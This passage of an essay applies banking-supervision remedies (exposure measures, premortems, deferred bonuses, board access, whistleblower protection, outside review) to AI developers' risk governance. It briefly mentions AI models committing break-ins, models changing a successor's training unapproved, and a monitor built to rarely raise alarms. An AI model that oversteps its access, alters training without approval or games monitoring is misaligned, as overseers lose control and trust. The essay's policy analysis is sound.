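Directors can also misjudge a danger because nobody has shown them how exposed the firm is. American supervisors tried to correct this after banks had lent heavily to developing countries. They adopted a single definition of a bank's exposure to a country and used it to make sure each bank knew how its exposure compared with other banks'. They also checked that each bank had a proper system for deciding how much to lend, and that its directors were told about any exposure above a set level.

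Guttentag and Herring call this "measure and confront". A bank can use it without anyone having to agree on how likely a default is. A director who hears that loans to one country equal half the bank's capital may still think a default is unlikely, but can't claim not to have known the figure. Guttentag and Herring think the method helps when the problem is inattention or poor communication between lending staff, senior managers and directors, and that it may restrain decision-makers who care only about the next year or two.

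They doubt that it is enough, because the pressures towards heavy exposure are so strong. Supervisors also tend to adopt it late. A jump in interest rates between 1978 and 1981 brought the American savings and loan industry, which specialised in mortgages, close to insolvency. Its supervisor did not begin to develop a similar approach to interest rates until 1984.

Guttentag and Herring wanted supervisors to go further and limit exposure, as they already limited how much a bank could lend to one borrower. Supervisors mostly required more capital instead, and banks found ways to comply without becoming safer. In 1985, for example, many banks sold their headquarters. A bank that had bought its building for 1 and sold it for 3 could record a profit of 2, which added to its capital, even though the building was already worth 3 before the sale.

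AI developers could measure their exposure in a similar way. They could count the unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive systems, or measure how much of the code used to train the next model has not been reviewed by a person. They could do this without estimating the chance of catastrophe. An exposure limit might forbid a model from changing its successor's training without a person's approval.

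Anthropic's admissions in August 2026 included facts of this kind, such as the 133 million chats without biological filters, but the company chose what to count and reported it afterwards. METR's pilot with four developers was more independent, because an outsider collected information on how each company used and monitored its models. Regulators would still need to define the measures and watch for developers improving them without reducing the risk. For example, a developer could reduce the number of unmonitored agents to zero by attaching a monitor that rarely raised an alarm.

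### Imagining that it has already happened

In a premortem, a team that is about to start a project imagines that the project has failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argues that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning.

Prendergast's model of yes-men suggests one reason why a premortem might work. An employee who wants to agree with the boss normally plays down bad news. In a premortem, the boss asks the team to imagine that the project has failed, so agreeing with the boss means explaining how. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out in a premortem that software for planning air campaigns would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers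 already had a shortcut that would solve the problem.

The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its popularity suggests. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible, but the researchers didn't judge whether the reasons were any good. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, corrects Klein's claim, based on this experiment, that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. Producing more scenarios would not obviously help a board that already dismisses the ones it has.

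In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for a swine flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed, an exercise called a premortem, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. It had also fallen furthest in that group, so it may just have been returning to its earlier level. But the rise resembles what the ECB saw at some banks, which could describe a serious loss but were then too hopeful about recovering from it.

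In the most encouraging study, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan.

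The researchers based the plan on a historical case, so they could also check the answers against what went wrong. The premortem teams were better at finding the rare and damaging problems that the people in the original case had missed. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons. However, the 101 participants formed only about twenty teams, and none of them would have lost a bonus by finding a fatal flaw.

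*Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Gandhi (2021) on work with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who had imagined succeeding. They also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

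People can accept that a disaster could happen and still see no reason to change. An AI developer might blame an imagined catastrophe on a reckless rival, or on a contractor's mistake, as Anthropic did when it first explained the break-ins by its models. Whoever runs the exercise could counter this by accepting only causes the company could remove, and by asking at the next meeting whether it had removed them.

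A premortem costs little, and a developer could hold one without a regulator or any agreed measure of loss. Anthropic's risk reports already describe paths to catastrophe, as a premortem would, but they mostly start from what a model might do and reason forwards. Training may also improve the judgement of the people who write such reports. *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that training made analysts less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed. But the directors who receive the reports may need the training more than the people who write them.

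### Holding back the bonus

Someone who sees the danger clearly and gains by hiding it needs a different remedy. In the earlier pay example, a manager who kept quiet about a shock with a 4 per cent chance of happening each year could expect 2.77 in bonuses over three years. Suppose the firm holds each bonus back for some years and cancels it if the shock comes in the meantime. A manager who speaks up runs a business half the size, but it is safe enough to survive the shock, so the manager is sure to receive bonuses totalling 1.5.

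| Years the firm holds back each bonus | Expected bonuses if the manager stays silent | If the manager speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The firm would have to defer bonuses for about fifteen years before staying silent was no longer profitable. European Union rules generally require banks to defer, for four or five years, at least 40 per cent of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks. If the firm deferred 40 per cent for four years, staying silent would still be worth 2.60. Deferral can also weaken an incentive, as it did for the loan officers whom Cole and colleagues studied.

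Recovering bonuses already paid works on the same principle and has the same problem with rare events. It also requires someone willing and able to collect the money, and nobody did so at Bear Stearns or Lehman.

The form of a deferred bonus may matter as much as the delay. In Bénabou's model, denial is most tempting when people's fortunes depend on everyone else's decisions. Bonuses held back as company shares create that dependence. A penalty tied to a manager's own decisions instead gives that manager more reason to accept bad news, though neither arrangement would correct an honest mistake.

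AI developers already hold back a good deal of pay, because staff earn their shares gradually. But staff earn them by staying, whether or not their judgement proves sound. Jacob Coxon gave up shares by resigning from Anthropic over safety, so the delay made it more expensive to leave in protest. A scheme aimed at disaster myopia would have to cancel an executive's shares for something short of a catastrophe, such as a later finding that a risk report had left out a danger the company knew about. Someone independent would have to make that finding. AI developers don't appear to have tried this.

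### A route to the board

Risk staff who report to the board can bypass the managers whose plans they question. Haldane wanted stress test results to go routinely to a bank's risk committee, so that someone would have to respond to them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions had a lower risk of extreme loss, though cautious boards may have caused both.

A hearing is not enough to stop a firm from dismissing a failure scenario. Roseman got one at MF Global and lost his job soon afterwards. Risk officers would be safer if no one but the board could fire them, and if the board had to record what evidence would change its mind. Directors who share the chief executive's optimism may still reach the same verdict.

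In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay model releases. Such a committee needs its own access to test results and the staff who produced them, since otherwise it hears only what management passes on. Its members should also have little to gain from a quick release. A record of the releases it had delayed, with its reasons, would help outsiders judge such a committee, which they can't do from its formal powers.

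### Protection for people who speak up

If the board won't listen, an employee can go to a regulator or the public. Whistleblower protection makes this less risky by forbidding the employer to punish them for it. It would have helped more in some of the earlier cases than in others. For example, somebody at Lehman could have sent the SEC the trial stress tests, and somebody at BAE Systems could have told the Ministry of Defence how much of the Nimrod's safety case was unfinished.

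Roseman had nothing comparable to report, because MF Global's directors had heard his warning and made a lawful decision that he thought unwise. Many whistleblower laws cover only breaches of the law, so they would not protect someone who reported such a decision.

SB 53 goes further by protecting certain employees of AI developers even if the company has broken no law, as long as they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. It also makes large developers give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. But the protection covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a problem might not qualify.

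Even with legal protection, employees who speak up may lose friends or future jobs, and may lower the value of their own shares. Whistleblower protection also doesn't help when everyone in the company sincerely thinks a danger is remote. It works best when one person has evidence that others are concealing, and an outsider is ready to read it.

### Who chooses the scenario, and who checks the answer

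Haldane gives two different answers on whether supervisors would choose better scenarios than banks. He says a long calm is just as likely to mislead officials as bankers, but later in the same speech he argues that the authorities should design the scenarios, partly because they "ought to be more immune to disaster myopia". Both points can be partly right, because supervisors have lived through the same quiet years as the banks but don't earn a bonus by keeping a scenario mild.

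Guttentag and Herring thought supervisors could resist the bias better than banks if they organised their work to counter it, with explicit procedures for identifying shocks. But they also recognised that a supervisor can't hold domestic banks to much stricter capital standards than foreign banks face without making them less competitive. If a government made only its own AI developers act on harsh scenarios, the developers would certainly raise the same objection.

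An outside reviewer can catch errors that the company and its regulator share, but only if the reviewer has access and uses it. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. METR read Anthropic's internal risk report and criticised it publicly, but Anthropic could have vetoed that review. The ECB can review a bank without the bank's permission. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office some comparable powers, such as demanding documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluating the models itself. To use these powers well, the office would need staff who understand the models about as well as the developers do.

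Any of these remedies can become a paper exercise, as stress tests did at some banks and the safety case did for the Nimrod. Publishing the results, as Haldane proposed, lets investors and rivals look for weaknesses that a supervisor missed, but it may also tempt a firm to write for the public. A regulator could reduce that temptation by publishing the scenario and the firm's response but withholding the most sensitive details, and by asking a year later what the firm had done. A developer that had described a path to catastrophe would then have to show that it had closed that path or explain why it had not.
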